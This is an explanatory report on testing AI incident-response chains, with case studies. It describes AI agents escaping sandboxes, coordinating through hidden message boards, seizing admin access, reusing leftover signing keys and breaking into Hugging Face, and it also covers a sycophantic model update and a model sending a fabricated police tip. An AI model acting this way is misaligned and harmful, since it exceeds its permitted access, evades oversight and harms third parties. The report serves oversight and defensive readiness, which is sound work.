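# Testing an AI system's consequence chain before deployment: walkthroughs, tabletop exercises and staging simulations

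## What a consequence chain is and what it means to test one

A consequence chain is the series of steps an organisation plans to take when an AI system crosses a limit the organisation has set. Staff or software notice the crossing, then people stop the system, tell those affected, repair the damage and decide whether the system may run again. Such plans matter most for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that act through other software. An agent can pay out money, send messages or change records many times before anyone looks. Testing the chain means finding out whether the planned steps would work before the system goes live.

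A decision boundary is a stated limit on what the AI system may do or decide, with a response that follows if the system crosses it. (Machine-learning researchers use the term differently, for the line along which a classifier separates one category from another.) Each step of the response is a link in the consequence chain, with an owner, an action, a time limit and a record. The chain starts with a trigger, which must be an event that a person or a program can observe. "The agent must treat customers fairly" is a reasonable aim, but it has no trigger until someone specifies which observable event would count as breaking it.

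As an illustration, an invented retailer lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and instructs the payment system to return the money. The retailer has set a limit of $5,000 of refunds an hour. A small separate program, the monitor, adds up the refunds and compares the total with the limit, but the payment system does not enforce the limit and will keep paying refunds after the total passes $5,000. The limit therefore depends on how well people and software respond to the monitor. If the agent starts paying out $200 a minute, it reaches the limit after 25 minutes. If the last unwanted refund goes out 40 minutes after that, the "time to stop" is 40 minutes, during which the retailer loses another $8,000.

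### What official guidance calls it

Neither "decision boundary" in this sense nor "consequence chain" is a standard term. Official guidance uses the terms incident response, escalation, containment and recovery. The main US text is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It groups the response itself under detect, respond and recover, and treats everything else as preparation or learning. In it, containment means preventing an incident from expanding. Escalation generally means adding resources or changing time frames, while elevation means bringing in more senior managers. Most offices use "escalate" for both, so the word can be ambiguous in a plan.

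NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advise developers to adopt a policy "laying out intended responses to defined scenarios", along with the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. This line, from their voluntary document *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is a close official match for a written consequence chain. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

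The borrowed vocabulary does not fit perfectly, because Nelson and colleagues wrote for cybersecurity incidents. Their definition, taken from US statute, covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and breaches of law or security policy. The refund agent in the illustration may overpay with valid credentials, on a system that nobody has broken into. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), by two NIST staff members, proposes separating attacks on AI systems from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction, and asks whether existing guidance is enough for both. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a second part of its incident guide for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The US agencies' new term "control incident" already covers an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions without instruction. For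 now, a retailer has to adapt the cybersecurity guidance by analogy, which works for most of the chain.

### The eight links

The chain has eight links: detect, alert, decide, contain, preserve evidence, notify, remedy and authorise restart.

Detection needs a criterion written down beforehand. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an event, which is anything observable, from an incident, which an organisation declares when an adverse event meets defined criteria. In the refund illustration the criterion is a number, so the monitor only has to add correctly and keep running. If it failed, ordinary security tools would probably not help, because a wrong refund can look like any other refund in their data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that network and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised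 agent actions. If the monitor crashes, refunds continue with no limit. This is presumably why the three agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages as well as for unwanted activity. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports both requirements.

An alert carries the detection to a person or program that can act on it. Nelson and colleagues recommend sending alerts to staff and to response tools, and suggest opening a ticket automatically for certain types of alert. It is more useful to record that an alert was received than that it was sent, because a message sent at three in the morning to an unread mailbox meets a requirement to "send an alert" but does nothing for the retailer.

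Then someone has to decide whether the alert is real and what to do about it. Refunds might pass $5,000 an hour because a manufacturer has recalled a faulty kettle and the retailer owes customers their money. Stopping the agent would then hurt those customers. Nelson and colleagues advise weighing known false positives before declaring an incident, and stating in the response policy which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. The decision can also be made in advance, as a rule that software applies. MeriTalk reports warnings at the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to consider such a rule. However, an automatic stop will sometimes block legitimate refunds, such as those for the kettle.

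Containment means stopping or limiting the system so that the harm does not grow. NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. Deciding what to cut off is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent reaches several tools and services and may still have access to others after one machine is isolated. ExecutiveGov lists the workshop's alternatives, including revoking credentials and limiting the agent's authority. In the illustration, closing the chat window on the retailer's website would stop new complaints but might leave a queue of approved refunds still paying out. Withdrawing the agent's permission to instruct the payment system could stop both. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises drawing up a containment decision tree before any incident, setting out what staff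 can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

Preserving evidence is nominally the next step, but it competes with containment for staff time. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. Evidence from AI systems is also harder to recreate afterwards, since the same system may produce different outputs under similar conditions (a point ExecutiveGov takes from the workshop). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security company's co-founder, recommends relying on the log of the system that received the agent's instructions and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. For the retailer, that means prioritizing the payment ledger over any explanation the agent offers.

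Nelson and colleagues divide notification into coordination among the people handling the incident, formal notice to affected customers and regulators, public statements, and voluntary sharing with other organisations. The retailer would need to notify customers, its payment provider and perhaps the company that supplied the model, and each message needs its own sender and deadline.

The seventh link, remedy, has the weakest counterpart in the cybersecurity guidance. Nelson and colleagues use "recovery" to refer to assets and operations, including clean backups, repaired systems and confirmation of normal service. The agencies' ten practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, include notifying affected parties and sharing timelines and transcripts with them, but not compensating them. A retailer that followed both texts closely could restore its refund agent and still have customers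 waiting for money they were owed when the agent stopped, or customers whom it had chased for refunds paid in error. The organisation has to take this link from its own plan or from consumer law.

Restarting the agent is a separate decision, and commercial pressure is strongest at this point because the number of unanswered requests is growing. The National Law Review's summary lists fairly demanding steps to complete before resuming: checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, verifying that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident (for example by replaying it), and documenting both the decision and the remaining risk. A technician who turns the agent back on without these steps has skipped this link in the chain, even if the underlying fault is gone.

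Real responses do not follow the order neatly. Staff may tell a payment provider about the problem before they have contained it, and the search for evidence can continue for weeks after customers have been repaid. The steps form a chain because some depend on others. For example, staff cannot decide how to respond to an alert that never arrived, or repay the right customers without a record of who received what.

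### Two questions that are easily confused

A test of the consequence chain assumes that the AI system has crossed the boundary and examines what happens next, to find out whether the organisation will respond. Model evaluation addresses whether the system will cross the boundary. Evaluators run the system through many test cases and count how often it does something it should not.

Evaluators need to test separately how often a threshold is crossed and whether the response works, because a good result on one is no evidence about the other. Suppose they put 10,000 simulated requests through the refund agent in the illustration and the hourly total never passes $5,000. The retailer has learned that crossings are uncommon under those conditions, but not whether the manager on call at the weekend has permission to cut off the agent's access. Likewise, a flawless rehearsal of the response doesn't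 show how often the retailer will need it.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two fit together. If the agent pays out at a steady rate once it has gone wrong, then roughly

*yearly loss beyond the limit = crossings per year × payout per minute × time to stop in minutes.*

With three crossings a year, $200 a minute and 40 minutes to stop, the invented retailer loses $24,000 a year. Evaluation helps to estimate the number of crossings, and a test of the chain measures the time to stop. Halving either one halves the loss, but the time to stop is often easier to measure, because a crossing that happens three times a year may never appear in a test of ordinary length. The formula can understate the loss because it uses a typical time to stop. A single crossing late on a Friday that nobody notices until Monday morning could cost far more than the other two together.

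The cause of the crossing matters less at first than it does later, when someone has to decide whether a restart is safe. The model may have misread the refund policy, a customer may have tricked it with a carefully worded message, or a database fault may have doubled every order value. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, includes "unauthorized decisions" in its list of AI failures that involve no attacker. In all three cases, money leaves at the same speed and the same people have to stop it.

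NIST, NSA and CISA list testing an agent's technical controls before deployment as one practice, and drills of detection, response, recovery and reporting as another, under organisational readiness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, similarly warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that requiring organisations to report incidents or evaluate their models does not give them the capacity to respond to incidents.

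### Why accountability depends on the links

When an AI system causes harm, holding its owner to account requires at least a person who had the authority to act, a record of what happened and some remedy for the people harmed. These exist in practice only if the corresponding links in the consequence chain work, even if a company has written them all into a policy.

Authority is the part most likely to be written into policy but missing in practice. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone with a response duty the authority to carry it out. In the illustration, the retailer's policy might name the head of payments as the person who stops the refund agent. If she is asleep when the alert comes and her deputy's account lacks the necessary permission, nobody can stop the agent that night, and blaming her afterwards would hold her responsible for something she could not control. The problem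 gets worse when several companies share the chain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of the May workshop, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

A link in the chain needs an owner as well as a record. IMD, a business school, argues that a system can produce a complete audit trail without showing who understood what was happening or who accepted responsibility for it. This is a fair objection to plans that consist mostly of logging.

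A consequence chain is different from the "AI Accountability Chain" in US policy. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), published by NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, uses that term for a process in which evaluations and information about AI systems help determine who is responsible and what consequences follow. Those consequences come from outside the company, through liability law, regulators and the market, whereas a consequence chain consists of steps the company takes itself, many of them within minutes. The two are connected because a court or regulator trying to establish who knew what, and when, will depend heavily on what the company's staff wrote down and saved during the incident.

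### Three ways to test the chain

In a documented walkthrough, a reviewer traces one case through the chain, checking that each link has the documents, permissions and records it needs. For the refund agent, the reviewer would open the access list to see whether the deputy can cut the agent off.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people responsible say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. It brings out disagreements and gaps that documents don't show, such as two managers each believing the other makes the decision.

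A simulation runs in a staging environment, a copy of the live system kept separate from real customers and money. Testers start it with a synthetic trigger, an artificial event that registers on the monitor as a boundary crossing. They then watch the alert, the decision and the shutdown happen, and measure the time to stop.

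## Where real response chains have broken

Companies seldom publish how they responded to a failure, but a few incidents are documented well enough to trace the consequence chain. The oldest, at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, involved software with no machine learning. It is still the closest real parallel to the retailer's refund agent, because an automated system was losing money by the minute and staff had to notice and stop it.

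### Knight Capital: warnings that nobody read

Knight was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, sent orders to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the events of August 1, 2012 in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight consented to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

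The fault began in the last days of July, when a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was originally designed to stop sending orders to the market when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and never retested the function, so Power Peg would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

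Staff had a chance to find this before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders triggered the old function, and the router sent millions of orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It eventually lost over $460 million.

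The alert link had failed before 9:30, and the next two failed afterwards. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alert or stop the orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the problem worse because those servers also still held Power Peg.

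A documented walkthrough could have found the unowned emails and the missing disconnection procedure, but only if the reviewer had started from a malfunctioning router and asked who would hear about it and who could turn it off. Knight's compliance department had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, that review largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Reviewers who start from a list of existing controls tend to overlook the missing ones. I doubt that any review on paper would have predicted the mistaken fix, which people improvised under pressure, but a timed simulation with one faulty server might have revealed it.

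Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery test, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the 2012 losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

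### Cruise: the wrong kind of stop

If software makes the decision because people are too slow, its automatic response needs its own test. The crash that effectively ended the robotaxi company Cruise shows why.

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of how Cruise responded, and the engineering consultancy Exponent's partly redacted analysis of the crash.

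The car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped within two seconds. Then it moved off again with her underneath, dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Exponent found that the car moved again because its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from registering its position as a stopping place. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software classified as a vehicle fault.

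Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without investigating. The trigger worked, but the system then automatically selected a containment step that increased the harm. Nobody could have intervened in nine seconds. A tabletop exercise would have been little use. Finding the fault required a simulation in which the car misjudged an impact and had a person underneath it, and testers watched what it did after its first stop.

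The company's own response had a more common fault, a late alert. Contractors reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes and took over 100 photos and videos, and one contractor saw a trail of blood along the car's path. The car's full video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. An engineer had already worked out what had happened and posted it to the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m.

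By the morning meetings with regulators, over 100 employees knew about the dragging. Senior managers had spent much of the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. In the meetings they played the video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly.

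Cruise's omissions in writing were worse, because a bad connection cannot explain them. The report it sent the same day to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging, and a further report ten days after the crash did not correct this, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report, as Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes in his comments on the Quinn Emanuel investigation.

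The notify link therefore failed even though Cruise had a playbook for the most severe incidents, which set out roles and phases. At least one employee told the investigators that staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive", and the investigators thought other facts supported this. A drill would have shown that people could not follow the playbook at speed. A tabletop exercise could have covered the rest with fairly little effort, by asking the head of government affairs to say exactly what he would tell NHTSA and then adding an inject in which the video fails to play.

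These documents are less clear about whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone than about the timeline. Quinn Emanuel found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish intent. But its clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and Smith points out that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

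California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, and it absorbed the rest of Cruise into its own work on driver assistance.

### GPT-4o: a fault with no trigger

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 went better, and its main weakness came earlier in the chain. The update made the model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night,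 staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The GPT‑4o update was in use for about five days from first release to complete withdrawal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not publish how many received noticeably sycophantic answers.

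The weak link was detection. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement that could cross a limit. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. The mistake is understandable, because testers' vague unease is hard to weigh against favourable numbers unless someone has agreed in advance what that unease can block.

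OpenAI already had a written limit in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A reviewer could have gone through the document and asked, for each rule, which observable event would show that the model was breaking it and who would see that event. For the sycophancy rule, the reviewer would have found no answer. Managers would also have learned from a rollback drill that full withdrawal takes about a day. They could then have decided beforehand whether that was acceptable or whether they needed a faster partial fix ready, like the one they improvised on Sunday night.

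### Hugging Face: an early alert and a quick restart

The best-documented failure involving AI agents took place during testing, in an environment where OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

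- **May 26:** An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
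- **July 4–5:** Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down and set off another alert. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and revoked their credentials.
- **July 7:** After some repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **July 8–9:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again, this time through a different vulnerability.
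- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.
- **July 19–20:** A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and began containment.

(Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact on July 16, citing an earlier presentation by the company.)

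Detection worked on June 27, but responders then made a poor decision and did not bring in anyone more senior. OpenAI writes that even after the July 5 alert, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. Containment came on July 20, 23 days after the June 27 alert.

The restart link failed as well. Before resuming on July 7, OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities it knew about and removed the credential that agents had shared. But it had not dealt with agents cooperating to get out, and within two days they had found another way. Knight made the same mistake in 2011, when it fixed the particular fault but not the wider one.

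OpenAI discovered its own involvement partly by luck. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which the company describes as separate from the events leading to the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to help cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI concluded only then that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

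Containment continued after July 20. Some of the agents behind the July 19 activity ran on a different model. These agents found signing keys and forgery code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed the keys or code. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the main model family were shut down by July 23, but then found another copy still running and shut it down on July 29.

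A tabletop exercise could have tested the June 27 decision with almost no preparation. The facilitator would describe agents scanning the network and leaving each other messages, then ask who may stop the run and what evidence that person would need. Discussion alone is not enough to test containment. An opinion article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and lost their access. It recommends running the drill with agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. I would add a check for leftover credentials and files, given what happened on July 19.

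Hugging Face's own response chain also ran into trouble. Its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face used an openly available Chinese model to help end the attack two days after detecting it. Any exercise that fed realistic attack logs into the usual tools would have revealed the filter problem within hours.

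Outside investigators have confirmed more about the agents' behavior than about OpenAI's response. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the period in scope to July 7 to 13, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of June 27 and the response of July 19 and 20 fall outside that period, so the account of them rests on OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

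### Months before anyone outside knew

Hugging Face at least knew it was under attack. In other 2026 incidents, the affected organisation apparently went months without knowing. OpenAI agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on June 18, and OpenAI told Australia on September 10, 84 days later. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, and according to TechRadar the tip went undetected for 72 days, until about September 28. According to the same article, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

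These figures need more caution than those for Knight or Cruise, because the article is an opinion piece in which a security company's co-founder summarises what the developers disclosed. The 84 days run from the breach to the notice, so they combine the time OpenAI took to discover the access with the time it took to tell anyone. If discovery took most of that time, the remedy is better monitoring, but if OpenAI knew for weeks, it is a deadline and a named person to send the notice. The 72 days are easier to assign to one link in the chain, because they measure how long the false tip went unnoticed.

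Delay on this scale also damages the evidence. The article points out that many organisations keep the relevant logs for only 90 days. If one of them received a notice on day 84, it would have six days to save its records from the day of the breach.

A walkthrough could expose both kinds of gap. For detection, the reviewer would list every way the agent can send something out of the company, such as email, web forms and file uploads, and ask which log would record each one and who reads that log. In a simulation, testers could then send a harmless message to a test address and see whether anyone notices. For notification, the reviewer would ask which named person tells an outside victim, by what deadline, and how that person would find the right contact at a foreign government agency.

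A related allegation is that an AI company flagged a user's violent conversations before a school shooting and failed to pass them on. The dispute is about whether the conversations met the threshold for doing so. I would not classify this as a broken link in the same way as the others. If the conversations fell below a reasonable threshold, the chain worked as designed and the outcome was still terrible. If they were above it, somebody failed to follow the company's own rule. If the threshold was too high, every link could have worked without helping anyone.

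Of the three methods, a tabletop exercise is best suited to this kind of problem. The facilitator gives several reviewers the same borderline conversations, without telling them the outcome, and asks each to decide independently whether to notify the police. Wide disagreement would show that the threshold is too vague to apply consistently. The exercise cannot determine where the threshold should be, which depends on how many harmless users the company is willing to report in order to catch a dangerous one.

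### The failures by link

The table leaves out the school shooting, because the facts that would classify it are in dispute.

| Incident | Delay | Links that failed | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of unread emails, then about 45 minutes of faulty trading | Alert, decide, contain | Walkthrough starting from a router fault; timed simulation |
| Cruise, the car | 8.8 seconds from impact to final stop | Decide and contain, both automated | Simulation |
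| Cruise, the company | Over 4 hours from video to staff notification; written report uncorrected after 10 days | Alert, notify | Playbook drill; tabletop exercise |
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days from first release to full withdrawal | Detect | Walkthrough of the written rules; rollback drill |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 23 days from the June 27 alert to containment | Decide, contain, restart | Tabletop exercise; stand-down drill |
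| Medicare portal | 84 days from breach to notice | Detect or notify | Walkthrough of outgoing channels and contacts |
| Philadelphia police tip | 72 days undetected | Detect | Simulation with a harmless outgoing message |

In the three cases with the fullest records, someone at the company had the crucial information in time to use it. Knight's staff had the emails, Cruise's had the photos and later the video, and OpenAI's responders had seen the message board. Better sensors would have helped less than a rule about who had to act on the information and how quickly. This is a reason to start with walkthroughs and tabletop exercises, which are also the cheaper tests. The Cruise car is the main exception, and a serious one, because it misclassified an impact and discussion would not have found that error.

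But hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were. The 97 emails are damning because we now know what they meant. The SEC's order does not record how many similar emails Knight's staff received on ordinary days, when ignoring them did no harm. The on-call staff on June 27 may also have been right to dismiss many earlier odd alerts. A company that reacted to every such signal would constantly stop its systems, so a test should include some false alarms.

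These cases are also a selected sample. They became public because they caused large losses, a regulator investigated, or a victim or developer disclosed them. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and his own tally puts the true number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. A chain that stops a refund agent after two minutes produces no court filing and probably no news story, so the cases cannot show how often chains fail or which link fails most often. Which link gets blamed also depends partly on what the investigators were hired to examine. Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators and found a communication failure, while Exponent examined sensor data from the same night and found that the system had misclassified what happened.

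## Writing the chain so that it can be tested

A policy that "serious breaches will be escalated" would not have helped Knight Capital's technicians, who needed to know when to disconnect the router and who could do it. The policy also cannot fail a test, because it doesn't define "serious" and staff can call any breach they ignored minor. Nor does it specify who should be told, how quickly, or what that person may do about the breach, so an email to a colleague would count as escalation.

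AI developers have a similar problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks, and no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

To make the policy testable, an organisation has to replace the sentence with a specification. For every link, it should state the trigger, the owner and deputy, their authority, the action, the time limit, the record it leaves and what happens if the link fails. The table shows a specification for the invented retailer's refund agent. In this version of the example, the head of payments has given the on-call engineer authority to stop the agent.

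| Link | Trigger | Owner (deputy) | Authority and action | Time limit | Record | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Refunds in any 60 minutes pass $5,000 | Monitoring lead (data engineer) | Monitor checks the total every minute and raises an alert | 1 minute | Total and time of crossing | Monitor silent for 2 minutes: page the on-call engineer |
| Alert | Monitor raises an alert | On-call engineer (deputy engineer) | Paging tool calls the engineer, who acknowledges | 5 minutes | Times of page and acknowledgement | Repeat the page after 5 minutes; page the deputy after 15 |
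| Decide | Engineer acknowledges | On-call engineer (deputy engineer) | Checks recent refunds; may stop the agent without asking anyone | 10 minutes | Decision, reason and time | No decision: stop the agent |
| Contain | Decision to stop | On-call engineer (deputy engineer) | Revokes the agent's payment credential | 2 minutes | Payment provider's log, including the last refund | Call the provider's emergency line |
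| Preserve evidence | Agent stopped | On-call engineer (deputy engineer) | Copies the payment ledger and the agent's logs | 1 hour | Dated copies | Ask the provider for its records |
| Notify | Decision to stop | Head of operations, with legal approval (duty manager) | Tells customers and the payment provider | 4 hours | Messages and times sent | Chief executive decides |
| Remedy | Ledger copied | Customer service manager (team leader) | Pays customers still owed money; decides what to do about overpayments | 3 working days | List of customers and amounts | Head of operations takes over |
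| Authorise restart | Cause found and fix tested | Head of payments (finance director) | Approves restoring the credential | None | Signed approval and test results | Agent stays off |

Even the first trigger needs careful wording. "$5,000 an hour" could mean a clock hour or any 60-minute period. If the count restarted at eleven o'clock, the agent could pay out $4,900 just before eleven and another $4,900 just after, without starting the chain.

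Ownership and authority need separate entries, as the earlier example of the deputy without the necessary permission showed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes an example table of responsibilities. For taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, an engineer does the work, lawyers give advice and the communications team receives updates. Having one accountable role for each activity is a good rule, but the example has no deputies or time limits. Saul recommends a human owner for every credential an AI system uses, and a tested procedure for revoking each credential. He also recommends deciding in advance who may accept the disruption to the business from each way of containing an incident. At the retailer, that disruption is a queue of customers waiting for their money. An engineer who expects to be blamed for the queue may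 hesitate, so the table explicitly allows the engineer to stop the agent without asking.

The alert link needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which Nelson and colleagues replaced in 2025, advises trying the first person again, waiting "perhaps 15 minutes" and then going to someone more senior. An older entry in an IT security catalogue, *S 6.61 Escalation strategy for security incidents*, also tells organisations to check that the tools they use for escalation will still be available during an incident. A chat service that runs on the same servers as the refund agent might be unavailable then.

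If the engineer hasn't decided within ten minutes, the default is to stop the agent. For a refund agent, this is usually the less harmful mistake, but Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on it. The retailer could find orders marked as refunded when no money was sent.

The record has to be something the organisation can collect. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, reports that most AI systems in live use can log the prompt, the tools the agent called and the results, but do not expose the model's internal reasoning. On those systems, a specification that requires the agent's reasoning as evidence will always fail at that link. For containment, the retailer's table uses the payment provider's log instead.

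### Limits in code, monitored thresholds and judgement

The refund limit is a monitored threshold, so the agent can cross it. The retailer could instead enforce the limit in code by having the payment system refuse any refund that would take the total past $5,000. Testers can check an enforced limit quickly by requesting a refund that would exceed it. If the code works, the time to stop is close to zero.

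Like any automatic stop, an enforced limit would block the kettle refunds too, and somebody would still have to notice and help those customers. It also limits only what it counts, so a cap on refunds wouldn't limit store vouchers if the agent can issue those too. A sensible compromise is to keep the monitored threshold at $5,000 and add an enforced cap at $20,000. The retailer can then lose at most $15,000 beyond the threshold in any hour, however slowly staff respond.

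Some boundaries depend on judgement. The retailer might forbid its agent to pressure customers into accepting less than they are owed, and no counter can measure pressure reliably. The boundary still needs an observable trigger, which can be a person's decision. For example, a reviewer could read a sample of conversations each day and start the chain by marking one as pressure. Testers can then measure whether reviewers agree with each other and how long a marked conversation waits before anyone acts on it. ISA's *ICS4ICS Escalation Notification Declaration Template*, written for industrial control systems, has a similar arrangement in which responders pass on incidents that meet specific criteria and a designated commander decides whether to declare an incident.

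### Choosing the trigger

A broader trigger catches more failures that nobody thought of, but it also gives staff more false alarms. SC Media gives a sample rule that raises an alarm if an agent uses a credential from an unexpected place, calls a tool outside its task, or produces an amount of output more than three standard deviations above the historical average. If output followed a normal distribution and the monitor checked every minute, about two checks a day would exceed that threshold by chance. Retail sales are much less regular than a normal distribution, so the refund agent would probably cause more false alarms than that.

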